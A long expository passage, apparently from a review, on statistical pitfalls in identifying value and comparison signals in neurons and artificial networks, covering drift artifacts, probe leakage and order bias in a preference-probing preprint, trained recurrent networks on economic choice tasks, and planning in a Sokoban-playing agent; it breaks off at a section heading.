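With α at 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55, while the value of the other action stays where it was. The experimenter finds the α that best fits the animal's choices, calculates both action values on every trial, and fits each neuron's spike counts with

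spikes = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + noise

A coefficient counts as significant if its t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is above 2 or below −2. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant. If both are significant, it counts as a state-value neuron when they have the same sign and a policy neuron when they have opposite signs.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested the regression on 20,000 simulated neurons that each encoded one action value. It correctly identified 42% of them and missed the rest mainly because spike counts are noisy.

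### Neurons that merely drift

They then simulated neurons unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a small random step after every trial. The regression classed 42% of these as action-value neurons too. Just under 10% would be expected by chance, because each neuron was tested twice at the 5% level.

Real neurons gave similar results when the researchers paired them with simulated action values from unrelated sessions. The regression classified 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 43% of cells from rats' basal ganglia as "action-value neurons". It also classified 23% of recordings from rats' auditory cortex this way, although those rats were anaesthetised and hearing tones, so they were not valuing any actions.

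The t-test goes wrong because it treats every trial as a separate piece of evidence. Action values change slowly, since the animal learns gradually, and many firing rates change slowly as well. Two slow series often rise and fall together by accident. Suppose the action value correlates with itself one trial earlier at a, the firing does so at b, and both correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps. Then n trials are worth only about

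n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. The simulated sessions had 174 trials on average. If a and b are both 0.9, those trials are worth about 18, and the true standard error is about three times the calculated one. A t-value beyond 2 then turns up by accident about half the time. Longer sessions don't help, and can make things worse, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking even when the extra trials add little information.

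Testing on held-out trials is a standard protection against overfitting, but *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* warns that slow drift can produce false positives even with proper cross-validation. If the held-out trials are scattered through a session, each has neighbours in the training data with almost the same drift.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a different way to set the chance level. An action-value neuron should correlate better with the action values of its own session than with those of other sessions. They therefore regress its spike counts on the action values from many sessions, and count it as significant only if the t-value from its own session is among the most extreme 5%. A drifting neuron correlates just as well with other sessions, so it rarely passes. This session permutation test detected 29% of the true action-value neurons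 and misclassified about 10% of the drifting ones, as expected by chance. Applied to published recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, with a stricter threshold of 1%, it cut the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

Another remedy is to make the reward probabilities change quickly. If a colour tells the animal which of four pairs of reward probabilities applies, the experimenter can shuffle the colours from trial to trial. Once the animal has learned what the colours mean, the experimenter regresses each neuron's activity on the true reward probabilities, which no longer change slowly. In simulations, this method identified 59% of true action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of drifting neurons as action-value neurons.

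The offers in the two-juice task already change in this way, so drift adds noise to the responses of offer value cells but should not create them.

### A policy can pass for an action value

Shuffling trials does nothing about neurons that encode a different variable from the same decision. To show this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never computes an action value. It stores a single number W and takes action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−W)). After each trial it updates W by

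W ← W + α(2R − 1)(c − P)

where c is 1 if it took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2. If W is 0 and α is 0.17, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises W to 0.085 and P from 50% to 52%. The learner gets better at choosing, but the same W can go with two poor actions or two good ones.

An experimenter can still fit action values to this learner's choices, and neurons that encode P will correlate with those values. The standard regression classed 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons and only 14% as policy neurons. With the learner's choice added, the regression still classed 36% as action-value neurons.

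Treating a coefficient that is not significant as if it were zero can make a neuron that encodes policy look like an action-value neuron. Suppose a neuron encodes policy as the difference Q₁ − Q₂, so its true coefficients are equal and opposite. The regression estimates them as 0.60 and −0.43, each with a standard error of 0.25. The t-values are 2.4 and −1.7, so only the first is significant and the neuron counts as an action-value neuron for action 1. But policy coding requires only that the true coefficients add up to zero. The estimates add up to 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.35, which is consistent with zero.

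The table shows how often this happens to a neuron that encodes the difference, if the errors in the two coefficients are independent.

| Average t-values | Exactly one significant | Both significant | Neither significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 27% | 3% | 71% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 and −3 | 27% | 71% | 3% |
| 4 and −4 | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

A policy neuron with a moderately clear signal is therefore more likely to be classified as an action-value neuron than as a policy neuron.

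The remedy is to regress each neuron's activity on the sum and difference of the two values instead. These are uncorrelated if the two values have equal variance. A policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, and a state-value neuron only with the sum. An action-value neuron should correlate with both, because Q₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein required a correlation with both, in a shuffled task and after learning had settled, 32% of action-value neurons passed, along with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of neurons whose activity drifted. So the result favours action values only if more than 5% of a population passes.

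A neuron that encodes 0.8Q₁ + 0.3Q₂ would also pass this test, so someone still has to decide how unequal the two weights must be for the signal to count as an action value.

### What survives stricter tests

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their earlier recordings from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They used session permutation and three other tests. One of these, the pseudosession test, compared each neuron with action values from 500 simulated sessions of behaviour on the same task. The other two scrambled the neural data by splitting a neuron's spike counts into slow and fast waves, shifting the waves at random and adding them up again. The result drifts as much as the original but no longer lines up with the animal's behaviour.

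The ordinary regression found action-value signals in more than 10% of simulated neurons that were unrelated to the task, while all four stricter tests found them in about 5%, the rate expected by chance. On the real neurons, the pseudosession test and both scrambling tests found significant action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

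Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their data. All their sessions had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm changed sides at every block. The action values in different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A true action-value neuron would correlate with values from other sessions too, so the test could miss it. This objection is fair, and it makes the signals that did pass more convincing.

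The simulated neurons may have been too easy a test, though. The correlation in their underlying drift was 0.8 between consecutive trials and fell to about 0.1 after ten trials, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein are mainly concerned with drift over tens of trials. Session permutation doesn't depend on a model of the drift, so its positive results are the strongest part of the reply.

The evidence against a policy explanation is weaker, because Shin and colleagues counted a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity was significantly related to either action's value, which does not exclude policy or state value. Depending on the area, 26% to 62% of these neurons also followed the sum of the action values, 13% to 43% the difference, and 6% to 25% both. In five of the rats' brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the sum and difference were represented more strongly than the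 individual values. The researchers conclude that most areas mix these variables in varying proportions. Drift evidently does not explain all of the signals, but "action value" describes many of the neurons only loosely. If a population carries both the sum and the difference, each value can be recovered by adding or subtracting them, but this does not show that the brain started from separate values.

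### Value, or something that goes with it?

Hayden and Niv define value strictly, as a single number for an item's worth on a scale shared by all goods. They point out that anything valuable also tends to attract attention, cause arousal and make movements more vigorous, so neurons involved in any of these will correlate with value. A better regression cannot remove this problem. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, add that value can modulate a cell whose main function is something else. Expected reward changes firing even in the primary visual cortex, though nobody thinks animals compare options there.

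An apparent value signal may also be a signal of an option's identity. Some experiments use only three or four options, and Hayden and Niv point out that cells that merely distinguish these options can appear to encode their value. Suppose each cell fires at an arbitrary rate for each of three options. The three rates can fall in six orders, and in two of these the rate consistently rises or falls with value, so a third of the cells would seem to track value.

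Hayden and Niv also argue that many supposed value signals come too late to be inputs to a comparison. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Range adaptation could explain this, but Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons encoded a preference. A preference is the result of a comparison, so the inputs to that comparison would have to come from another signal.

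The hardest part of the case against value coding is a circularity in how value is measured. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with measured value. To distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference, they would need cases where one changes without the other. Some training methods do change which snack a person prefers without changing any reward, and orbitofrontal activity changes along with the preference. This could be evidence against value coding, or the snack's subjective value could have changed, and choices alone cannot show which.

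Hayden and Niv argue that choice often doesn't require computing a value for each option. When a swarm of bees looks for a new home, each scout checks three or four of about twenty relevant features, and checks them poorly. The scouts then compete to recruit followers until one site wins. An observer would find signals that correlate with the quality of each site, even though no bee has calculated any site's value.

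Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that a universal scale of value exists. In their example, a university must choose between a candidate with the better citation record and one with the better teaching ratings. They hold that no common unit makes 22 points of one worth more or less than 3 points of the other, so the selectors have to decide which kind of value matters. Their argument has less force for the two-juice task, because monkeys trade one juice for another at a fairly steady rate.

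### How far the replies go

The objection that these cells signal an offer's identity rather than its value is weak when offers come in many quantities. A cell's firing rates can rank six quantities in 720 possible orders, and only two of those orders rise or fall steadily with quantity, so about 0.3% of cells with arbitrary rates would appear to track value. Offer value cells respond almost linearly to added drops. The satiety experiment by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also counts against identity, because the signals changed while the liquids stayed the same.

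Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, tested whether spatial attention explains value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. They showed monkeys two pictures associated with different amounts of juice and cued the animals to watch one of them for a change in brightness. The monkeys attended to the cued picture, but their orbitofrontal neurons mostly encoded the value of the picture associated with more juice, whether or not it was cued. So spatial attention does not explain the signal. But the neurons encoded the value of the other picture only weakly, which does not fit well with the idea that the region holds both values ready for comparison. The encoding may have been weak because the monkeys did not have to choose between the pictures.

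Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on addition. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two novel offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. There is no reason to expect this from a code for identity, attention or a planned movement. A positive result would be impressive, but a negative one would be harder to interpret because a second helping is often worth less than the first.

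In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) used an electric current to bias choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. This is the best answer to the suggestion that value signals are by-products with no effect on choice. A change in choices alone would not be enough to show that a signal represents value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue that two experiments in which activating striatal neurons changed animals' behaviour are not evidence for action values, because exciting neurons that encode a policy would also change behaviour. The orbitofrontal result is more specific because the bias depended on the value ranges. It does not show whether the brain uses one scale for juice, money and friendship.

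A signal can also represent value without being an input to the choice. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) used a two-step task to separate value's role in learning from its role in choice. A rat first chose one of two ports. Its choice made one of two further ports available, with odds of 80% to 20%, and the rat had to visit that port to find out whether it held water. The rats learned the values of the second pair of ports from experience and used the odds to work out the values of the first pair. Orbitofrontal activity in six rats followed the values they were learning about and only weakly followed the values they were choosing between. When the researchers silenced the region, the rats' behaviour changed in a way that the researchers' model reproduced only if they disrupted learning, not choice.

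Padoa-Schioppa has replied to such findings that monkeys in the juice experiments "are no longer learning anything", so the signals cannot be for learning (quoted in Barack, 2025, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*). Miller and colleagues point out that animals often keep adjusting from trial to trial even in well-practised tasks that do not reward them for it. The disagreement may partly reflect a difference between the tasks, since the monkeys saw the terms of each juice offer on a screen while the rats had to remember each port's past rewards.

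Barack also describes a rival theory, in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the animal's situation, including features such as value and which rule currently applies. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, favour a similar view, partly because animals can make simple value-based choices without the region. If this theory is right, the value signals are real, but a correlation with value captures only part of what the neurons encode.

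### What a linear probe cannot tell apart

Probes of artificial networks can go wrong in the same ways as regressions on neurons. Suppose a network's units carry only the difference between the values of A and B, and that the two values are independent with equal variance. The difference then correlates with the value of A at 1/√2, or about 0.71. A probe for the offer value of A will therefore explain half of that value's variance, even though the network does not represent it separately. Training a second probe to predict the sum of the two values would reveal the error, because the sum is uncorrelated with the difference and the probe would fail.

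A researcher can also mistake separate values for a comparison. One common design records the activations h_A while the network processes option A and h_B while it processes option B, then trains a linear probe on the difference between them. But the probe's score is

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

where w contains the probe's weights. For example, let w be (1, 0.5), h_A be (3, 1) and h_B be (2, 4). The difference in activations is (1, −3), which scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Scored separately, the options get 3.5 and 4.0, which also differ by −0.5. Every linear probe on the difference is thus equivalent to one that scores each option alone and then subtracts. However accurate it is, it cannot show that the network stored a comparison, because the probe could be doing the subtraction.

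Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew a claim that had overlooked this. The preprint examines Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its text through the same layers four times. Kirin used pairs of replies to the same request, with a record of which reply a person preferred, and trained classifiers to pick the preferred reply from the model's activations. In the first version, a small nonlinear network called the evaluator was right 95.2% of the time, a linear probe on the difference between the two replies' activations 84.5%, and a probe that labelled replies one at a time only 21.75%. Kirin took the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model encodes preference as a comparison. In the third version, from November 2026, the three figures are 64.7%, 61.5% and 54.9%.

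When the two linear probes rank the same pairs, they score 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model read each reply in a separate run, so it could not compare them, and any comparison had to happen in the probes.

### How 95% became 65%

The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. Rerunning that test on 8,552 pairs gave 94.9%. With the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. If s(A, B) is the score with A first, and a positive score favours the first reply, then the score has two parts:

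content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Suppose A is the preferred reply, and the score has a content part of −0.2 and an order part of 1.3. The evaluator slightly favours B on content, but when A comes first the total score is 1.1, which the original test would count as correct. The 64.7% comes from scoring each pair in both orders and using only the content part.

To check for an order effect in the first version, Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But a correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, and the bias was mostly such a constant. The bias also made accuracy seem to rise from 83% to 95% and then fall to 62% over five rounds of training, which Kirin first attributed to the learning-rate schedule. With both orders scored, accuracy rose slightly,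 from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no collapse in between.

The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. Each pair gave two rows, the difference between the replies and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the rows at random between training and testing, so the test included reversed copies of training rows. A probe that has fitted a row automatically gets its reversed copy right. The same kind of split explains the 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The two replies shared a conversation, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. Keeping everything from a pair on the same side of the split removes both effects. For an agent that acts over many steps, the equivalent is to split by episode, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

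Careless data handling can also hide a signal. In the second version, Kirin shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only place the two replies differ. This left 649 of 8,000 test pairs with identical inputs, and the scoring counted all of them as errors. Giving these ties half credit raises the probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

### Finding the right level of chance

A permutation test can catch the errors that inflate accuracy, but only if it repeats the whole procedure. Kirin's original test put the preferred reply first in each pair, so a full permutation test would choose the "preferred" reply by coin toss and then put that reply first. The evaluator would favour it 94.9% of the time when the coin picked the truly preferred reply and 80.8% when it picked the other. It would therefore score about 88% on meaningless labels, and that, rather than 50%, is the right baseline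 for the reported accuracy. If the test randomised the labels but left the replies in their original order, the score would be 50% and the bias towards the first reply would go unnoticed.

The way a researcher shuffles the labels also affects whether they detect the leak between training and test data. If they reverse the labels of whole pairs at random, the mirror images survive, and a probe trained on the meaningless labels will still beat 50%, which reveals the leak. Shuffling every row separately destroys the mirror images and hides the leak. For a network whose activations change slowly over an episode, the equivalent of session permutation is to pair the activations with values from other episodes.

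None of these controls shows that the network, rather than the probe, computed the value. If one drop of juice A is worth three of B, a linear probe with weights of 3 and −1 on the raw numbers of drops predicts every choice. It would do so even on the input to a network that computes nothing. A fair test measures how much better the probe predicts choices from the network's activations than a baseline of the same capacity does from the content of the options alone.

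Kirin compared a linear probe with two simple baselines. Picking the longer reply has 51.8% accuracy, and a rule based on the replies' lengths and the overall size of the activations has 52.9%. The linear probe is 8.6 points better. A model trained on the words of the replies would be a stronger baseline.

Kirin also tested for comparison with nonlinear readers, to which the identity does not apply. A small network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that saw both replies at once reached 65.6%, a difference of 0.7 points with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4. This result is inconclusive under the rule Kirin had fixed in advance. Two further comparisons, one using all four passes and one using a related model, found no advantage for seeing both replies. The test covers one family of models and one dataset. The model itself had processed the replies separately, so even a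 clear advantage would have shown only that a reader gains from seeing them together.

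## Do networks trained on economic choices develop the same signals?

Artificial networks can learn the monkeys' task, and researchers can then inspect every unit and cut any connection. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained two recurrent networks together. The decision network received the offers and chose between them. The value network predicted the upcoming reward from the decision network's activity and choices, and these predictions guided the decision network's training. When the rewards made one drop of A worth 2.2 drops of B, the trained decision network was indifferent between one drop of A and 2.0 drops of B. Of the active units in the value network, roughly 60% tracked an offer value, 20% the chosen value and 20% the choice identity.

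All three kinds of signal known from the orbitofrontal cortex therefore emerged in a network that takes no part in choosing. A researcher could delete the value network after training without changing any of the system's choices. This fits Miller and colleagues' view that orbitofrontal value signals in rats are used for learning. It also means that finding the three signals somewhere in a trained system doesn't show that they contribute to its choices.

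### One network that chooses and predicts reward

Battista and colleagues gave both jobs to a single recurrent network, and trained 20 such networks from different random starting points. Each had 256 units, 80% of them excitatory and 20% inhibitory. The units' activities r follow

τ · dr/dt = −r + max(0, W_rec · r + W_in · u + b + noise)

where u is the list of inputs, W_in contains the strengths of the input connections, W_rec contains the strengths of the connections among the units, b is a constant for each unit and τ is 100 milliseconds. The two equations for mutual inhibition have the same form, with −w as the connection between two groups. The difference is that training, not a modeller, sets most of these numbers.

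Each network learned five tasks with five goods, A to E, worth 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 per unit, respectively.

| Task | Options | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | C or E in varying quantities | Comparing two values |
| Risky | C or E, each with a probability of paying out | Combining quantity and probability |
| Bundles | B and C together, or D and E together | Adding values within an option |
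| Ternary | A, C or E | Comparing three values |
| Sequential | C and E one after the other, in either order | Remembering the first offer |

The network's inputs were the quantity and probability of each good, a signal to wait and a cue for the task. The inputs did not include the value of each good, so the network could learn it only from the size of its rewards. For example, three units of C, each worth 2, at a probability of 50% have an expected value of 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, but the network received either 6 or nothing when it chose them.

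One set of outputs gave the policy, which is the probability of choosing each option or continuing to wait. A value output predicted future reward and guided training, like the critic in an actor-critic algorithm. Training stopped once the network completed at least 99% of trials without responding too early and took the best offer in at least 90% of those. The relative values the researchers inferred from the network's choices closely matched the ones they had set.

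### The same units, in the same order

All 20 networks developed the familiar signals. After the offers appeared, the share of units tracking offer value peaked first. The share tracking chosen value rose next, followed by the share tracking choice identity. The shares for the main variables reached about 40% to 50%. Most units tracked one variable throughout the trial, but some went from tracking offer value to tracking choice.

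How specialised the units look depends on the threshold for including them. Battista and colleagues calculated the share of a unit's variance that each variable explained at each moment, then compared pairs of variables by subtracting one share from the other. When they included units for which either variable explained at least 0.5% of the variance, they found widespread mixed coding. When they raised the threshold to 50%, the differences formed two clusters, as they would if each unit specialised in one variable. They conclude that the population is mostly mixed but contains a group of specialised units. Their earlier preprint, from March 2025, used a single threshold of 30% and reported only the specialised (categorical) coding.

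The strict threshold creates part of the gap between the clumps. Chosen value and choice identity are nearly uncorrelated in the two-option tasks, so the shares of variance they explain in one unit can't add up to much more than 100%. A unit with 45% explained by each fails the threshold, while a unit with 60% and 30% passes, so evenly mixed units are the most likely to be excluded. The loose threshold instead lets in units with very weak signals. An R² of 0.005 is a correlation of only 0.07, which is easy to detect in 5,000 trials but leaves 99.5% of the unit's variance unexplained.

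A more basic worry is that these units can appear without any relevant training. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) simulated the two-juice task with 500 units whose random connections never changed. Training changed only the connections from these units to two outputs. The units received the amounts of the two juices, but no information about A being worth twice as much as B or about which juice the outputs selected. The network still contained offer value, chosen value and choice identity units, and units in nine of the ten categories that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had considered for neurons.

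In a large network whose units randomly mix two amounts, some units will happen to track almost any variable correlated with those amounts. A fair test would therefore compare a trained network with the same network before training. The more convincing evidence in Battista and colleagues' study comes from the connections and the effects of removing them.

### Values in the input connections

To find out where a network stores its exchange rate, Battista and colleagues trained 50 more networks on the risky task alone. Good C was worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times as much as good E, with ten networks for each ratio. The average strength of the input connections for C's quantity increased with the relative value they inferred from the network's choices (R² = 0.84). If these connections store the exchange rate, a network could adapt to a new good by changing only them, as Battista and colleagues propose.

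The researchers made the goods' value ranges comparable by capping each good's quantity at 10 divided by its value, so more valuable goods also came in smaller amounts. This complicates the result, because the stronger connections for C might reflect its narrower range of quantities as well as its value. Training networks on goods with different values but the same range of quantities would separate the two. A more direct test would strengthen the connections for one good in a trained network and measure how far the choice curve shifts.

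The ablation mentioned earlier set W_rec to zero, so each unit responded only to its inputs. The networks still had value information but could not choose. In the intact networks, the two main directions of variation in the population followed chosen value and choice identity. After the ablation, they followed the sum and the difference of the two offer values, from which each offer value can be calculated. According to the preprint, the ablated activity no longer encoded chosen value or choice identity.

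This is good evidence that the values form before the units interact. The failure to choose is weaker evidence that the missing connections had compared the values, because Battista and colleagues measured it by the share of trials the network completed. To complete a trial, the network must wait for the go signal and then respond, so it can fail by responding too early or never responding, even if it has compared the offers well. The difference between the values was also still present, so a newly trained output might have picked the better offer from the sign of that difference.

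### Do the inputs multiply?

Battista and colleagues argue that the input stage also multiplies quantity by probability. Units that add up their inputs can't multiply exactly, but a threshold helps them approximate it. If q is the quantity as a fraction of its maximum and p is the probability, a unit that computes max(0, q + p − 1) outputs zero unless q + p is greater than 1. In the ablated networks, the product of quantity and probability explained the activity better than their sum. Ten other networks, trained only on trials where either quantity or probability varied, still chose well when both varied.

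Neither result shows that the networks rank offers by the product. The unit just described depends only on the sum of q and p, but if q and p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product explains 93% of its variance and the sum only 75%, because the threshold makes the response nonlinear. A chooser that took the offer with the larger q + p would also make no errors on the restricted training trials. On the full range of offers, it would choose correctly about 92% of the time, above the 90% that training required.

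A network can compare options by their expected value or by a shortcut that usually agrees with it, the sum q + p, where q is the quantity offered as a fraction of the maximum and p is its probability. Testing the network on offers with equal sums would settle which one it uses. For example, half the maximum quantity at 50% is worth nearly twice as much as 85% of the maximum at 15%, but q + p is 1 in both cases.

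### Competition between the options

Battista and colleagues grouped the units by type and by the variable they tracked, then averaged the connections between groups. Excitatory units for choosing C strongly drove inhibitory units for choosing C, which suppressed the excitatory units for choosing E. Likewise, excitatory units for E strongly drove inhibitory units for E, which suppressed the excitatory units for C. This is mutual inhibition, but each group of inhibitory units favoured one side, whereas in Wang's model both sides share one inhibitory pool. The pattern appeared in all five tasks.

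Silencing whole groups of units in the risky task showed that accuracy depended on many of them. Silencing the inhibitory choice units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory ones. This supports a role for inhibition in the choice, though silencing a group removes everything its units do. Deleting only the connections between rival groups would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

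The competition may also explain why some units fire less as value rises. All the input connections are excitatory, so without inhibition a higher value could only increase a unit's activity. When Battista and colleagues silenced every unit whose activity fell significantly with offer value or chosen value, accuracy dropped substantially in all five tasks. They take this to mean that these units sharpen the contrast between options. That is plausible, but they compared the silenced networks only with intact ones, not with networks that had lost as many other units. With thousands of trials, even a slight negative slope counts as significant, so the silenced group may have been large.

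The tasks seem to share much of this circuit. In one network examined in detail, silencing the units active in every task impaired all five, whereas silencing a group specific to the sequential task mainly impaired that task. Networks trained only on the ternary task could also do the standard and risky tasks straight away, which would not happen if they had learned a separate list of choices for each task.

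### Chosen value because training asks for it

The value output offers a simpler explanation for the chosen-value units. Training maximised a combination of three terms:

policy term − 0.5 · value error + 0.01 · randomness of the policy

The policy term favours actions that earn more than expected. The value error is half the squared difference between the reward predicted by the value output and the actual reward. The policy and value outputs both read from the same 256 units, and both terms change the connections among those units. The value error therefore shrinks when the units carry information that predicts the reward.

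Once the offers are visible, the best predictor of future reward is the value of the option the network will take. Suppose that option is worth 4 and will be delivered in one second. Future rewards lose 1% of their weight with every 20-millisecond step, so the value output should be about 4 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 2.4. This output technically learns state value, which is almost the same as chosen value when a network nearly always takes the better offer. Training therefore pushes the units to encode chosen value, whether or not the comparison depends on it. The preprint notes that the value output encodes chosen value "by design".

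The value output may also have helped to shape the stage that computes the offer values. Battista and colleagues suggest that the ablated activity emphasises the sum of the offer values because the sum predicts the chosen value well, and later stages have to produce the chosen value.

Mutual inhibition can also create a chosen-value signal as a by-product, so the chosen-value units have two possible sources. The trained networks relied on the excitatory chosen-value units, since silencing them reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory choice units. But this doesn't show why the signal arose, because a network that has to carry a signal for one output may come to use it for another.

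An experimenter could separate the two sources by letting the value output read the shared units without its errors changing them. If as many chosen-value units still appeared, the competition would be the better explanation. Battista's *neural-circuit-economic-choice* provides the training code, so others could run this experiment. Song and colleagues keep the two networks separate, but they report only that the decision network contained units with diverse responses, not how many tracked chosen value.

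### Networks built differently

In Battista and colleagues' network, each good has its own input channels for quantity and probability, and the policy has outputs for particular goods or bundles, so the network doesn't have to learn which number belongs to which option. This is why a researcher can look for the value of good C in one set of connections. In a network that receives an image or a sentence, the same input may describe any option. The network would have to compute an option's value from several inputs together, and no single set of input connections would need to contain the exchange rate.

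The researchers also fixed the sign of every connection, as in the brain, where a neuron usually either excites or inhibits all its targets. An excitatory unit for choosing C can therefore suppress a unit for choosing E only through an inhibitory unit. Most artificial networks have no such restriction, so one unit can suppress another through a single negative connection. In such a network, a lack of separate inhibitory units would not be evidence against comparison. Negative tuning would also be weaker evidence of competition, because a negative input connection produces it without any.

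A network without either constraint can look very different inside. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles of Distributed Economic Choice*, trained networks to choose between two gambles based on their amounts and probabilities. The networks had three layers of 20 units and no recurrent connections. They chose the better gamble about 85% of the time across 300 networks.

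The network's choices depended on which gamble was worth more, but it had no separate offer value units, meaning units dedicated to one gamble. A unit that responded positively to the value of the left gamble tended to respond negatively to the value of the right one, so it roughly tracked their difference. The correlation between the two effects was −0.58 in the first layer and −0.93 in the third. Value and comparison developed together over the layers instead of in two stages. The researchers also found no units with a common scale for value, since gambles with the same expected value but different odds produced different activity.

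In these designs, researchers also built the last step of the comparison. Balasubramani and colleagues took the larger of two outputs. Song and colleagues converted the decision network's scores into probabilities that add up to one, so raising the score of one option lowers the probability of the others. This step could do the whole comparison, with the network supplying only a separate score for each option. The competition among units in Battista and colleagues' networks is evidence that some of the comparison happens before the output.

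### Hard choices that take no longer

The options competed in Battista and colleagues' networks, even though response times did not depend on the difference in value between the offers. People and animals often take longer over close decisions, but the absence of this slowing in a network does not rule out comparison.

The likely reason is that the competition ended before the go signal, which is when the researchers began measuring response times. The offers had already been visible for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds by then. In the earlier example of mutual inhibition, a circuit with strong suppression nearly settled between offers worth 1.0 and 0.9 in five times the response time of its groups, or half a second if that response time is 100 milliseconds. The trained networks have different connections and may be faster or slower, but their outputs for the two options did begin to diverge before the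 go signal. A network can therefore compare offers without responding more slowly to hard choices.

To look for an effect of difficulty, an experimenter could let the network respond as soon as the offers appear and make later rewards count for less. Song and colleagues did both in a version of the moving-dot task. This would not help for a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrent connections, such as the one Balasubramani and colleagues trained, because such a network takes the same number of steps for every pair of offers. If a recurrent network has to wait before responding, the experimenter can instead measure how long the outputs for the two options take to diverge after the offers appear, and whether they take longer when the options' values are close.

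## How does a Sokoban-playing network select between paths?

The networks trained on the monkeys' tasks receive each offer as a few numbers, but a network that plays Sokoban has to find its own options. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A box can often reach a target by more than one route, and the player has to choose between them.

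In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network following a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 playing area. The network loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it and gains 10 for finishing the level. After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of the levels in a standard test set and 76.6% of those in a harder one.

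The Sokoban agent consists only of a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters, trained by an actor-critic method, with one output for the policy and another that predicts future reward. It has no built-in planner, whereas game programs such as AlphaZero have a hand-written search procedure that tries out sequences of moves before choosing one.

The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. The same weights apply at every square and mostly connect each square to itself and its immediate neighbours, so a signal crosses the board step by step. For every move the agent makes, the three layers run three times, and each run is called a pass.

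Extra passes improve the agent's success rate, which rose by 4.7% when the researchers made it wait for six steps before its first move. The agent also gains time by walking in circles before it touches a box. Forced waiting removed about 75% of these early circles, so most of them probably serve to delay the first push.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another agent of the same design and looked for plans inside it (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For each square, they used a linear probe to predict from the activations at that square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the plan.

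Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive passes, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first, then a longer one that worked replaced it. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans.

They then steered the agent in two sets of 200 levels that offered a short route and a long one. In the first set the agent walked the route, and in the second it pushed a box along it. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move to the square where that route began. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of the second. With random directions of similar size,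 it pushed the box the long way in 4% to 32%. The plans therefore guide behaviour, but this doesn't explain why the agent takes the short route without steering.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a selection step in their own agent and found none. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and they saw no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

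### Path channels

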